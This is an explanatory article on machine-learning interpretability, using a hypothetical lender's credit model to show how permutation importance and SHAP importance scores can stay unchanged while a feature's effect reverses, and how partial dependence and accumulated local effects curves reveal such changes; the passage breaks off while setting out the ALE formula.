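# How feature importance scores can miss changes in a model's behaviour, and what feature-effect curves show

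## What importance scores and effect curves measure

Feature importance scores and feature-effect curves both describe how a machine-learning model uses its inputs. An importance score is a single number measuring how much the model relies on an input. A feature-effect curve plots how the model's output changes, on average, across that input's range. The score can stay the same while the curve turns upside down, as the example of a hypothetical lender shows.

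A lender uses a model to predict what percentage of a loan an applicant will repay within a year, and uses this prediction as a credit score. Once a year, an analyst retrains the model on the latest loans, then checks its accuracy and how important income is to it. This year, both are the same as before, but a higher income now lowers an applicant's credit score, whereas it raised the score under the old model. Neither check detects this change, which is called an effect reversal.

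The model is a function, $f$, that takes facts about an applicant, called features (income, age, existing debt and so on), and returns a number, the prediction. The outcome is the percentage that the applicant actually repays, which the lender learns only a year later. A loss measures how wrong a prediction was. A common loss is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. In the example, "as accurate" means having the same average squared error.

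Suppose both models are linear, so each feature adds a fixed amount per unit to the prediction, and the analyst fits them by least squares, which chooses the amounts that minimise the average squared error. The analyst measures income in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average, and income is unrelated to the other features. Each additional standard deviation of income raises the predicted credit score by 5 points in the old model and lowers it by 5 points in the new one. Both models have an average prediction of 80, and each has an average squared error of 100 on the loans from its own period.

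### Two importance scores

Permutation feature importance (PFI) is the rise in a model's average loss when one feature's values are shuffled across the data. To compute it for income, the analyst takes a table of past applicants with known outcomes and works out the model's average loss. She then shuffles the income column, so that each applicant receives somebody else's income, and leaves every other column and the outcomes alone. The incomes in the table are the same as before, but they no longer carry any information about who repaid. She runs the unchanged model on the shuffled table and subtracts:

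$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X^{\pi(j)}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here $X$ stands for the features, $Y$ for the outcome, $L$ for the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average and $X^{\pi(j)}$ for the feature table with column $j$ shuffled. Each shuffle is random, and *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) reports that the estimate depends heavily on which shuffle is used, so analysts average over several.

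Some authors measure importance as a ratio of losses rather than a difference. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the loss with the feature scrambled divided by the loss without scrambling. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Values below 1 can occur when a model predicts that the outcome rises with a feature but in the data it falls, so that scrambled values produce a smaller loss than the real ones. The ratio may be easier to compare across models, according to *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018), but it becomes numerically unstable when the original loss is close to zero.

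The PFI of the lender's models can be calculated without shuffling. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected PFI per row is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature. Income has a variance of 1 in these units, so the old model's PFI is 2 × 5² × 1 = 50. Shuffling income raises the loss from 100 to 150, a ratio of 1.5. The new model's coefficient is −5, whose square is also 25, so its PFI and loss ratio are the same as the old model's.

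Another importance score, the mean absolute SHAP value, is based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses them to divide one prediction among the features. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the features of one case one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features.

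*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with a toy model that gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and then revealing the cough raises it to 80. Fever gets 20 points in this order and 40 in the opposite order, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. The cough's SHAP value is also 30, and together they account for the 60 points between the average risk and this patient's risk.

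The same procedure gives fever a value of 10 for a patient who has fever without cough, −30 for one who has cough without fever, and −10 for one with neither. Add up the four and the result is zero. A plain average would therefore make fever look irrelevant, which is a good reason to drop the signs before averaging. The sizes average to 20, and this is fever's mean absolute SHAP value. In general, with $\varphi_{ij}$ for the SHAP value of feature $j$ in row $i$ and $m$ rows,

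$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\varphi_{ij}|$$

The global importance chart in the SHAP software library shows each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, according to the library's *bar plot* documentation. For an applicant whose income is one standard deviation above average, the SHAP value for income is +5 under the lender's old model and −5 under its new one, but the absolute value is 5 under both.

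PFI compares predictions with outcomes, so it needs labelled rows, which the lender has to wait a year for. The mean absolute SHAP value needs only the model and a set of applicants, so the analyst can compute it on the day of the retraining.

PFI and SHAP importance can also give conflicting results. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 features of pure noise and a target unrelated to any of them, then trained a gradient-boosting model (an ensemble of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before) on a small sample. The model overfitted, picking up accidental patterns in the sample. On fresh test data, PFI correctly rated every feature irrelevant, since none of them helped to predict the target. SHAP importance still highlighted the features that the model was using.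 Molnar and colleagues recommend PFI on test data to assess whether a feature helps the model to generalise, and SHAP importance to assess what the predictions depend on. *Null importance* (2026) argues that the word "importance" covers several fundamentally different notions of relevance. An analyst who reports that the importance of income is unchanged should therefore name the measure.

### The effect curve

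A feature-effect curve traces the average prediction as one feature moves through its range. The most familiar version is the partial dependence plot (PDP), which sets the feature to a given value $x$ in every row, leaves the rest of each row alone, and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, x_{i,-j})$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for everything in row $i$ except feature $j$, and $n$ is the number of rows. There is no $Y$ in the formula, so the curve needs no outcomes. It is also in the units of the prediction, where PFI is in the units of the loss (squared percentage points, in the lender's case, which few people have a feel for).

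Both models' curves pass through 80 at the average income. From one standard deviation below the average to one above, the old model's curve rises from 75 to 85, while the new model's falls from 85 to 75. An analyst can easily see the difference by plotting the two curves together.

Permutation importance and partial dependence both date from 2001. Breiman's *Random Forests* introduced a method that combines many randomised decision trees, and offered estimates of variable importance as a start on understanding how the resulting "black box" works. His version of permutation importance was specific to such forests, and Fisher and colleagues later extended the idea to prediction models in general. Friedman (2001) introduced partial dependence in *Greedy function approximation*, the paper that set out gradient boosting. Both tools were introduced alongside new kinds of model that were too complicated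 to read directly, but they work on any model that returns predictions.

### Reliance and direction

How much a model relies on a feature is a separate question from what the model does as that feature changes. Molnar and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define a feature effect as the direction and size of the change in the prediction when the feature's value changes, and feature importance as the feature's contribution to the model's performance or to the variance of its predictions. They class PFI as an importance method and the PDP as an effect method. They class individual SHAP values as effects, which makes sense because those values keep their signs. Averaging their absolute values turns them into an importance score.

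Hooker and Mentch show that if a feature has coefficient $\beta$ in a linear model, the slope of its PDP is $\beta$ and its PFI depends on $\beta^2$. In a least-squares model, we can calculate a feature's importance from the slope and the feature's spread, but we can't recover the slope from the importance, because 5 and −5 have the same square.

Could an analyst then keep the score and add a plus or a minus sign? In a linear model, yes. In general there may be no sign to add. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *$\phi$-Table*, prove this with a small construction. They take two independent features, $u$ and $v$, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $u$ be distributed symmetrically around zero. The model's prediction depends on the square of $u$ and linearly on $v$:

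$$f(u, v) = a\,(u^2 - 1) + c\,v$$

If $a$ is large enough relative to $c$, $u$ has the higher mean absolute SHAP value. But the best straight-line summary of the model gives $u$ a coefficient of exactly zero, because the fall on one side of the U cancels the rise on the other. The same would be true of a credit model that favours middle incomes over both low and high ones, except that the U would be inverted. Such models need a curve to describe them, and a change from a slope to a hump is as much a change in behaviour as a reversal of the slope.

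The score still provides information that the curve lacks. Lundberg, Erion and Lee also trained a model of mortality on a United States health survey, and found that systolic blood pressure had a large impact only for the minority of people whose pressure was high. An effect curve can be steep in a region with few people, and the curve alone does not show how few. An importance score takes their number into account because it averages over the people in the data.

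### Frozen, retrained and continuously updated models

The lender's model changed because somebody retrained it. Whether the effect of income should have changed direction depends on the data. *iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) separates changes in data using the formula $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is how common each kind of case is and $P(Y \mid X)$ is how outcomes are distributed for cases of that kind. Virtual drift is a change in $P(X)$ alone. If the lender opens a branch in a rich district, it will see more high incomes, but an applicant with given features is as likely to repay as before. Real drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Suppose the lender launches a risky loan that mainly attracts high earners, many of whom fail to repay, and the type of loan is not among the features. High earners with the same features as before are now less likely to repay,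 so a model that learns from the new loans should change.

A frozen model is one that nobody updates while the data change. Its function $f$ stays fixed, so its partial dependence on a fixed set of rows cannot change, but its use of a feature can stop making sense. If the lender had kept the old model after the relation between income and repayment reversed, the model would have kept adding 5 points per standard deviation of income when it should have subtracted 5. The average loss would have doubled to 200. Shuffling income would then have reduced the loss to 150, giving a PFI of −50 and a ratio of 0.75, which is in the odd region below 1 that Fisher and colleagues describe.

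| | Old model, old loans | New model, new loans | Old model, new loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| PFI of income | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value of income (if incomes follow a bell curve) | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Slope of the PDP for income | +5 | −5 | +5 |

So a jump in PFI on a frozen model reflects a change in the world, since the model has not changed. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it unchanged on the next three years. They used the actual durations to divide the model's loss among its features. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the loss at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased it. They traced this to new technology and staffing, which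 had changed how long one treatment for the condition took. They call this feature drift. By the definitions above it is real drift, because the same patient details now went with a different duration.

Retraining replaces one function with another at a known date, so the analyst can run both versions on the same rows. The versions may differ because of drift, but they can also differ without it. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on quite different features, and retraining can produce another of these models. The new version may also be a different type of model. Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, points out that an analyst can't compare the coefficients of a logistic regression with the splits of a decision tree but can compare the two models' PFI. She can also compare their effect curves,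 which likewise need only predictions.

A continuously updated model learns from each observation as it arrives, so $f_t$ gives way to $f_{t+1}$, perhaps many times a minute. Muschalik and colleagues give online credit scoring and the monitoring of machinery through sensors as examples. Any curve goes out of date as the model changes, and recomputing it in full after every update soon takes too much computation. They illustrate the problem with a synthetic stream in which salary is at first irrelevant to the classification, so its curve is flat. Real drift then makes salary relevant, and the curve is no longer flat. Virtual drift later moves salaries into a new range, which the curve must then cover. A good importance score should also change when salary becomes useful, but it is much less likely to reveal a change in the direction of a feature's effect if the feature stays equally useful.

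## Which changes leave an importance score unmoved

Other changes besides an effect reversal can leave PFI unchanged. To find them, we need to break down the rise in loss caused by shuffling a column, which takes a few lines of algebra for squared error.

### What PFI measures under squared error

In an additive model, each feature contributes its own amount to the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The contribution of feature $j$, written $g_j(X_j)$, can have any shape. For example, income's contribution to a credit score might rise up to some income level and then stay flat. The feature's PDP is the same curve as $g_j$, shifted up or down by a constant.

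Let $R_j$ be the part of the outcome that is left after we subtract the contributions of all the other features:

$$R_j = Y - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k(X_k)$$

The model's error for an applicant is $R_j - g_j(X_j)$. Shuffling replaces the applicant's income, $X_j$, with somebody else's, $X_j'$, and leaves $R_j$ alone. The average squared errors before and after the shuffle are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_j - g_j(X_j))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[R_j^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[R_j\, g_j(X_j)] + \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)^2]$$

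$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_j - g_j(X_j'))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[R_j^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[R_j]\,\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)] + \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)^2]$$

The outer terms are the same in both lines, because the shuffled column contains the same incomes as the original. The middle terms differ. After the shuffle, an applicant's income is unrelated to $R_j$, so the average of the product is just the product of the averages. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

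$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(R_j,\; g_j(X_j)\big)$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. PFI is therefore high when the model's contribution for income closely follows whatever the other features leave unexplained. Fisher and colleagues give the same result for linear models in the form of a ratio, and point out that it extends to additive models, since shuffling a feature is equivalent to shuffling its contribution.

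Now suppose that the outcome is itself a sum of true effects, $h_k(X_k)$, plus noise that averages zero for every kind of applicant. If the features are independent of one another, any mistakes the model makes about the other features are unrelated to income, and the formula shrinks to

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_j(X_j),\; g_j(X_j)\big)$$

For a correct model, $g_j$ equals $h_j$, so their covariance is the variance of $h_j(X_j)$. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* that the PFI of feature $j$ is then $2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_j(X_j))$. The features need not be independent, because a correct model leaves exactly $h_j(X_j)$ plus noise for feature $j$ to explain. If the features and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, the correct model is linear and PFI is $2a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, where $a$ is the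 feature's coefficient, so PFI does not depend on the sign of $a$.

Hooker and Mentch's formula for least-squares models looks the same but does not assume that the model is correct. The proof in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), a later version of their paper, shows why. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that the errors on the training data are uncorrelated with every feature, and the terms that involve the errors then vanish. We can apply the same idea to any additive model. Since $R_j$ is the feature's own contribution plus the model's error, $Y - f(X)$, we can split the covariance in two:

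$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(g_j(X_j)\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y - f(X),\; g_j(X_j)\big)$$

The variance term depends only on the model and the feature's distribution, and the covariance term depends on whether the model's errors still vary with the feature. Successful retraining removes such errors, which brings the covariance term close to zero. PFI can then change only if the variance of the feature's contribution changes.

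These formulas describe averages over an unlimited population, but an analyst has a finite table and an imperfect model. For finite tables, *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (2019) reports that in a fitted additive model, the product of a feature's contributions at its real and shuffled values averages approximately zero over random shuffles, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of test rows. For imperfect models, Gregorutti and colleagues trained random forests of 1,000 trees on simulated data with two correlated features. Averaged over 100 simulations, PFI rose and fell with the correlation much as the formula predicts, although they note that nobody had yet proved this convergence for correlated features. *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* (2019) also reports simulated scores approaching their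 theoretical values for linear and polynomial relations. With a trigonometric relation, PFI was worse at separating relevant from irrelevant features when the sample was small. The variance formula is therefore a reasonable guide to PFI in a well-trained forest, but a poorer one when data are scarce.

### Different effects with the same score

Suppose income follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is independent of the other features. Each additional unit of income raises repayment by 2 points, and the model has learned this. The contribution $2x$ has a variance of 4, so PFI is 8. Each other row in the table shows a different situation after retraining, again with a model that has learned the true relationship.

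| True and learned effect of income | Distribution of income | PFI | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | average 0, standard deviation 1 | 8 | 1.60 |
| $-2x$ | average 0, standard deviation 1 | 8 | 1.60 |
| $\sqrt{2}\,(x^2 - 1)$ | average 0, standard deviation 1 | 8 | 1.37 |
| $2x$ | average 5, standard deviation 1 | 8 | 1.60 |
| $x$ | average 0, standard deviation 2 | 8 | 1.60 |

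The U-shaped effect in the third row has the same PFI because the square of a standard normal variable has a variance of 2, and multiplying the square by $\sqrt{2}$ doubles its variance to 4. The change is still large for individual applicants. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations below average used to lose 4 points for it and now gains about 4.2.

In the fourth row, the lender has moved into a much richer market. The effect is still $2x$, but income now adds 10 points to a typical applicant's prediction instead of 0. PFI does not change, because variance measures distances from the average, and the average has moved with the applicants. In the last row, incomes are twice as spread out, but each unit of income changes the prediction by half as much. These changes cancel out in PFI, so an analyst who looked only at PFI would miss both.

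In an additive model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus the average contribution. For $2x$ this is $2x$ itself, so the mean absolute SHAP value is $2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 1.60. The U-shaped effect has a lower value, 1.37, because more of its variance comes from a few applicants with extreme incomes, and squaring gives those applicants more weight than taking the absolute value does. With 1,000 applicants, the sampling error of the 1.60 is about 0.04, so the difference is big enough to notice.

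The mean absolute SHAP value can also stay the same while PFI changes. If we make the U slightly steeper, with a factor of 1.65 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, the mean absolute SHAP value returns to 1.60 and PFI rises to about 10.9. An analyst who records both scores is therefore more likely to notice a change of shape than one who records either alone. A reversal leaves both scores unchanged, so recording both doesn't help detect it.

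SHAP scores also depend on which applicants serve as the baseline. The 1.60 in the fourth row assumes that the analyst calculates the average contribution from the new, richer applicants. If she keeps last year's applicants as the baseline, the SHAP value of income is about 10 for a typical new applicant. The mean absolute SHAP value is then 10 instead of 1.60, so the score reflects the shift.

In *φ-Table* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested how often features with high SHAP importance have a clear direction of effect. They built a synthetic dataset from features with known roles, including two with linear effects, one with a symmetric nonlinear effect, a pair that interact and one of pure noise. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and fitted a linear summary of the model to the top ones. Over 100 repetitions, the summary always gave the two linear features the right sign,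 but many of the other top-ranked features had no clear direction. Because the data are synthetic and Kim and colleagues chose several of the features for their lack of direction, the experiment can't show how common such features are in practice.

Yes-or-no features behave the same way. Fisher and colleagues work out the ratio version of PFI for a medical treatment. They assume that the model is correct and that, among patients with the same characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Their formula squares the treatment's average effect. Suppose half of the patients receive a drug that shortens everyone's recovery by 2 days, and recovery times otherwise vary with a variance of 1. Shuffling the treatment column triples the loss. If the drug lengthened recovery by 2 days instead, shuffling would still triple the loss, so a hospital that tracked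 only this ratio could not tell that the drug had become harmful.

### Correlated features

Applicants with higher incomes tend to have more savings. Suppose that income and savings each have a standard deviation of 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that each unit of either adds 1 point to repayment. Both features then have a PFI of 2. If the effect of income reverses and the model learns this, both scores stay at 2. The covariance between income and repayment, a much simpler statistic, falls from 1.5 to −0.5. The analyst can calculate it without a model, although it mixes the effect of income with that of savings.

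Shuffling income on its own creates unrealistic applicants, such as people with very low incomes and huge savings. To avoid this, some analysts shuffle income only among applicants whose other features are similar. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* proves that, for a linear model, this replaces the variance of income in the formula with its variance among similar applicants, which is 0.75 in the example. The coefficient is still squared, so the score is 1.5 both before and after the reversal.

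A score for the two features together does detect it. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*, extend PFI to groups of features. They shuffle the columns of a group in the same order, so that each applicant receives the income and savings of one other person. For a correct model, the group's PFI is twice the variance of the group's combined contribution. In the example, this is

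$$2\,(1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5) = 6$$

before the reversal and

$$2\,(1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5) = 2$$

after it. High income and high savings used to push the prediction in the same direction, and now they partly cancel out. This works only if the features are correlated and only one of them reverses. If both reverse, the group's PFI stays at 6. If they are uncorrelated, it is the sum of the individual scores, 4, whichever way the effects point.

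PFI also responds to the correlation between features. Gregorutti and colleagues consider two features that are equally correlated with the outcome. If that correlation is 0.7 and the outcome has a variance of 1, each feature's PFI is 0.98 when the two features are uncorrelated and 0.27 when the correlation between them is 0.9. PFI can therefore fall by more than 70% while each feature remains as closely related to the outcome as before, because when one feature is shuffled, the other still carries much of the same information.

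### Other loss functions

In many cases, the importance score would also miss a reversal under a loss function other than squared error. Suppose that income is independent of the other features and that its distribution is symmetric, so that an income one standard deviation above the average is as common as an income one standard deviation below. Now suppose that applicants with high incomes start to repay exactly as otherwise identical applicants with incomes equally far below the average used to, and vice versa. If we reverse the model in the same way, its new prediction for an income of $x$, measured from the average, is its old prediction for $-x$.

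We can match every applicant in the new world with one in the old world who has the mirror-image income and is otherwise the same. Both get the same prediction and have the same chances of each outcome, so their expected loss is the same under any loss function. They are also equally common, because income is symmetrically distributed and unrelated to everything else. The average loss is therefore the same in both worlds.

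The same matching works after shuffling, because each applicant in the new world receives a random income, and the mirror image of a random income is also a random income. The average loss after shuffling is therefore the same too, and so are the difference and the ratio between the losses before and after shuffling. The argument doesn't require an additive model, so it holds even if the effect of income depends on age.

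Mirroring is one example of a transformation that changes individual values but leaves the overall distribution as it was. Let $T$ be any such transformation of feature $j$, and apply it to both the truth and the model, so that

$$f_{\text{new}}(x_j, x_{-j}) = f_{\text{old}}\big(T(x_j),\, x_{-j}\big)$$

Every loss-based importance score stays the same. For example, if income is recorded as a percentile, from 0 for the poorest applicant to 100 for the richest, all values are equally common. $T$ can then swap the lower and upper halves by adding 50 to every percentile below 50 and subtracting 50 from the rest. A credit score that used to rise steadily with income now rises up to the median, drops sharply, and rises again. For a categorical feature, $T$ could swap two regions with equal numbers of applicants.

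The same argument applies to scores that involve training a second model. One common approach is to delete the income column, retrain, and measure how much worse the new model is. After mirroring, the table without income is statistically identical to the old one, so the retrained model has the same loss as before. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows that, under squared error, several methods estimate the same quantity, whether they retrain the model without the feature or perturb the feature in a fixed model. This quantity, called the total Sobol' index, is the average share of the outcome's variance that remains when we know every feature except one. Ordinary shuffling belongs to the same family when features are independent, according to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). A share of variance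 has no direction, so switching between these methods will not reveal a reversal.

Real incomes are not symmetric: a few people earn far more than the average, and nobody earns far less than nothing. For a correct additive model, this makes no difference, provided that the noise is unrelated to the features and the loss depends only on the error. After shuffling, the error is

$$h_j(X_j) - h_j(X_j') + \text{noise}$$

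where $X_j$ and $X_j'$ are the incomes of two people chosen at random. Either of them could have come first, so the difference between their effects is as likely to be +3 as −3. Reversing the effect flips the sign of every difference and leaves their distribution unchanged. A reversal could still move the score if the feature is skewed and interacts with others, but then the size of the movement depends on the details of the interaction, and the analyst could not tell from the score that the direction had changed.

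With classifiers, PFI can miss even more. Suppose the lender predicts only whether an applicant will default, and measures loss by the share of wrong predictions. As Gregorutti and colleagues point out, shuffling a feature then affects the loss only if it changes the predicted class. If the model's probability of default falls from 30% for the poorest applicants to 10% for the richest, it never reaches 50%, so the model predicts "no default" for everyone and the PFI of income is zero. PFI would still be zero if the probability instead rose from 10% to 30%, or from 1% to 49%. A lender that sets interest rates by the probability would charge its customers very different amounts.

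Gregorutti and colleagues also describe a version of PFI for classifiers that compares log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default) before and after shuffling. If the model is additive on this scale, the result is again $2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_j(X_j))$. The wider range from 1% to 49% changes this score, but the reversal does not.

### Changes that the model has not learned

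In all these cases, the model has learned the change. If it has not, a reversal makes PFI negative, as it did for the lender's frozen model. The table starts from the earlier model with the effect $2x$ and shows what happens as the true effect of income gradually weakens, disappears and then reverses. It compares a frozen model, which keeps using $2x$, with one that the analyst retrains at each stage. The noise in repayment has a variance of 1.

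| True effect | Frozen model: average loss | Frozen model: PFI | Retrained model: average loss | Retrained model: PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| $x$ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| none | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $-x$ | 10 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| $-2x$ | 17 | −8 | 1 | 8 |

The frozen model's final PFI of −8 follows from the split formula. The variance term is still 8, because the model has not changed. But the model still predicts $2x$ when the truth is now $-2x$, so its errors are $-4x$ plus noise. Their covariance with $2x$ is −8, which doubles to −16, so PFI is 8 − 16 = −8.

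A negative PFI that is too far below zero to come from random shuffling is a strong sign that the model has the feature's effect wrong. Fisher and colleagues show that when a model has a ratio below 1, there is often a better model that ignores the feature. Here, a model without income would have a loss of 5 instead of 17.

The retrained model's PFI falls to zero and then climbs back to 8, so an analyst who checked only at the beginning and the end would see no change. If she also checked along the way, she would see a dip and might investigate, but she couldn't tell from the score alone whether the old effect had returned or the opposite one had replaced it. She would see no dip if the reversal were sudden and the model learned it before her next check.

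PFI on a frozen model can fall even when the feature has not become less useful. Suppose the true effect of income changes from $2x$ to the U-shaped effect in the earlier table, while the model keeps using $2x$. The two effects are uncorrelated, since the U goes up on both sides, so PFI falls from 8 to 0 and the loss rises from 1 to 9. Income is still as informative as before, and retraining the model with a more flexible shape would bring the loss back to 1. But the analyst might conclude from the fall in PFI that income no longer matters and remove it from the model.

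Some changes also leave a frozen model's PFI unchanged. If a recession makes everyone repay 10 points less, the outcome shifts by a constant, which has no effect on a covariance. The PFI of income therefore stays at 8, although the average loss rises from 1 to 101. The ratio version of PFI falls from 9 to 109 divided by 101, or about 1.08. But the ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to the model's use of income. If the variance of the noise in repayment doubled, for example, the ratio would fall from 9 to 5. For a frozen model, the analyst should therefore look at the average loss as well as PFI.

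### Scores that do not use outcomes

The mean absolute SHAP value, by contrast, would be 1.60 for the frozen model at every stage of the reversal, because it doesn't use outcomes. Like the variance term in the split formula, it measures the size of the model's contribution, but it includes no counterpart to the covariance with the errors. Molnar and colleagues warn that most interpretation methods describe the model rather than the process that generated the data, and that analysts often use them to draw conclusions about that process.

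The same split helps explain why PFI and SHAP importance disagreed in Molnar and colleagues' simulation of pure noise. Suppose an additive model has learned an accidental effect for a useless feature. The feature's contribution has a positive variance, so its SHAP importance is positive. On fresh data, though, the contribution only adds error, and the covariance term exactly cancels the variance term, so PFI is zero.

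Some scores that do not use outcomes come directly from the effect curve. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, start from the observation that a feature with a flat PDP has little influence on the prediction. They measure how far the curve is from flat. For a continuous feature, they calculate the PDP at $k$ values and take the standard deviation:

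$$i(x_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Big(\mathrm{PD}_j(x_{jm}) - \overline{\mathrm{PD}}_j\Big)^2}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{PD}}_j$ is the average height of the curve at those values. For a categorical feature, they take the difference between the highest and lowest points and divide it by four, which roughly approximates a standard deviation.

One test of the method used a gradient-boosting model of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The curves for overall quality, neighbourhood and living area varied a lot, while those for pool quality and the number of kitchens were nearly flat. The top three features were the same under the method's score and the boosting model's built-in measure, although neighbourhood and living area swapped places. This suggests that the score ranks features sensibly, at least for this model and dataset.

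It discards direction as thoroughly as the other scores do. Greenwell and colleagues show that, for a linear model whose features are independent and evenly spread over the same range, the score is proportional to the absolute value of the coefficient. They also simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome was

$$Y = 1 + 3X_1 - 5X_2 + \text{noise}$$

with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score was about 0.90 for the feature with the rising curve and 1.48 for the one with the falling curve. Their ratio, 1.65, is close to the ratio of the slopes without their signs, 5/3. That is what an importance score should show, but nobody could tell from 0.90 and 1.48 that the two effects point in opposite directions.

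If the analyst calculates the curve at every observed income, its standard deviation is 2 in all five rows of the earlier table of learned effects. For a correct additive model, PFI is twice the square of this score, so the two miss the same changes. The score depends on which values the analyst uses. Greenwell and colleagues suggest using only the deciles (the nine values that divide the data into ten equal groups) to save time on large datasets. At the deciles, the straight line scores 1.64 and the U-shaped effect only 0.91, because the steep ends of the U lie mostly beyond the outermost deciles. The score would then clearly show a change from a line to a U. It would still miss a reversal at any fixed set of values, because turning a curve upside down does not change its standard deviation.

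The range used for categorical features misses more changes. Suppose the average predicted repayment is 70% for car loans, 80% for home improvements and 90% for medical bills. The score for loan purpose is the range, 20 percentage points, divided by 4, which is 5. It stays at 5 if car loans and medical bills swap averages, or if the average for home improvements changes to any other value between 70% and 90%.

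Like SHAP importance, a PDP-based score stays the same for a frozen model on fixed data, even when the true relationship between the feature and the outcome reverses. It can also be close to zero for a feature that the model uses heavily, if interactions make the feature's effects on different rows cancel out in the average. Greenwell and colleagues recommend studying the curves alongside the scores, and list the need to construct the PDPs first as an advantage of their method. The analyst can then plot the curves without further computation.

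## How to compute a feature-effect curve

To draw a feature-effect curve for income, the lender's analyst needs a table of applicants, a grid (a list of incomes at which to calculate the curve) and a model that returns predictions. The two standard methods are the PDP and the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve.

Six applicants are enough to work through both methods by hand. Their incomes and savings are in tens of thousands of dollars, and the model predicts the percentage that each will repay as

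$$f = 50 + 2 \times \text{income} + \text{income} \times \text{savings}$$

An extra unit of income therefore adds more to the prediction of an applicant who has savings.

### The partial dependence plot

The analyst chooses a grid of income values: 1, 2, 4 and 10. She sets every applicant's income to 1, keeps their savings unchanged, runs the model and averages the six predictions. Then she does the same with 2, 4 and 10.

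| Applicant | Income | Savings | Prediction | Income set to 1 | Set to 2 | Set to 4 | Set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 52 | 52 | 54 | 58 | 70 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 54 | 52 | 54 | 58 | 70 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 56 | 52 | 54 | 58 | 70 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 66 | 54 | 58 | 66 | 90 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 68 | 53 | 56 | 62 | 80 |
| F | 10 | 3 | 100 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| **Average** | | | 66 | **53** | **56** | **62** | **80** |

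The averages in the last four columns are the heights of the PDP, which is a straight line that rises by 3 points per unit of income. The income term contributes 2 of those points, and the interaction contributes 1 because average savings are 1. The last four numbers in each applicant's row are the heights of that applicant's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, so the PDP is the average of the ICE curves.

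### The ALE curve

Daniel Apley proposed the ALE curve as an alternative to the PDP for correlated features. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, moves each applicant's income only to the two ends of a short interval around its real value. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range of incomes into intervals that contain about the same number of applicants.
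2. For each applicant, predict once with income at the upper end of the interval and once with income at the lower end. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the applicants.

If the interval ends are $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, and interval $k$ contains the $n_k$ applicants in the set $I_k$, steps 2 to 4 give the height of the curve at $z_m$:

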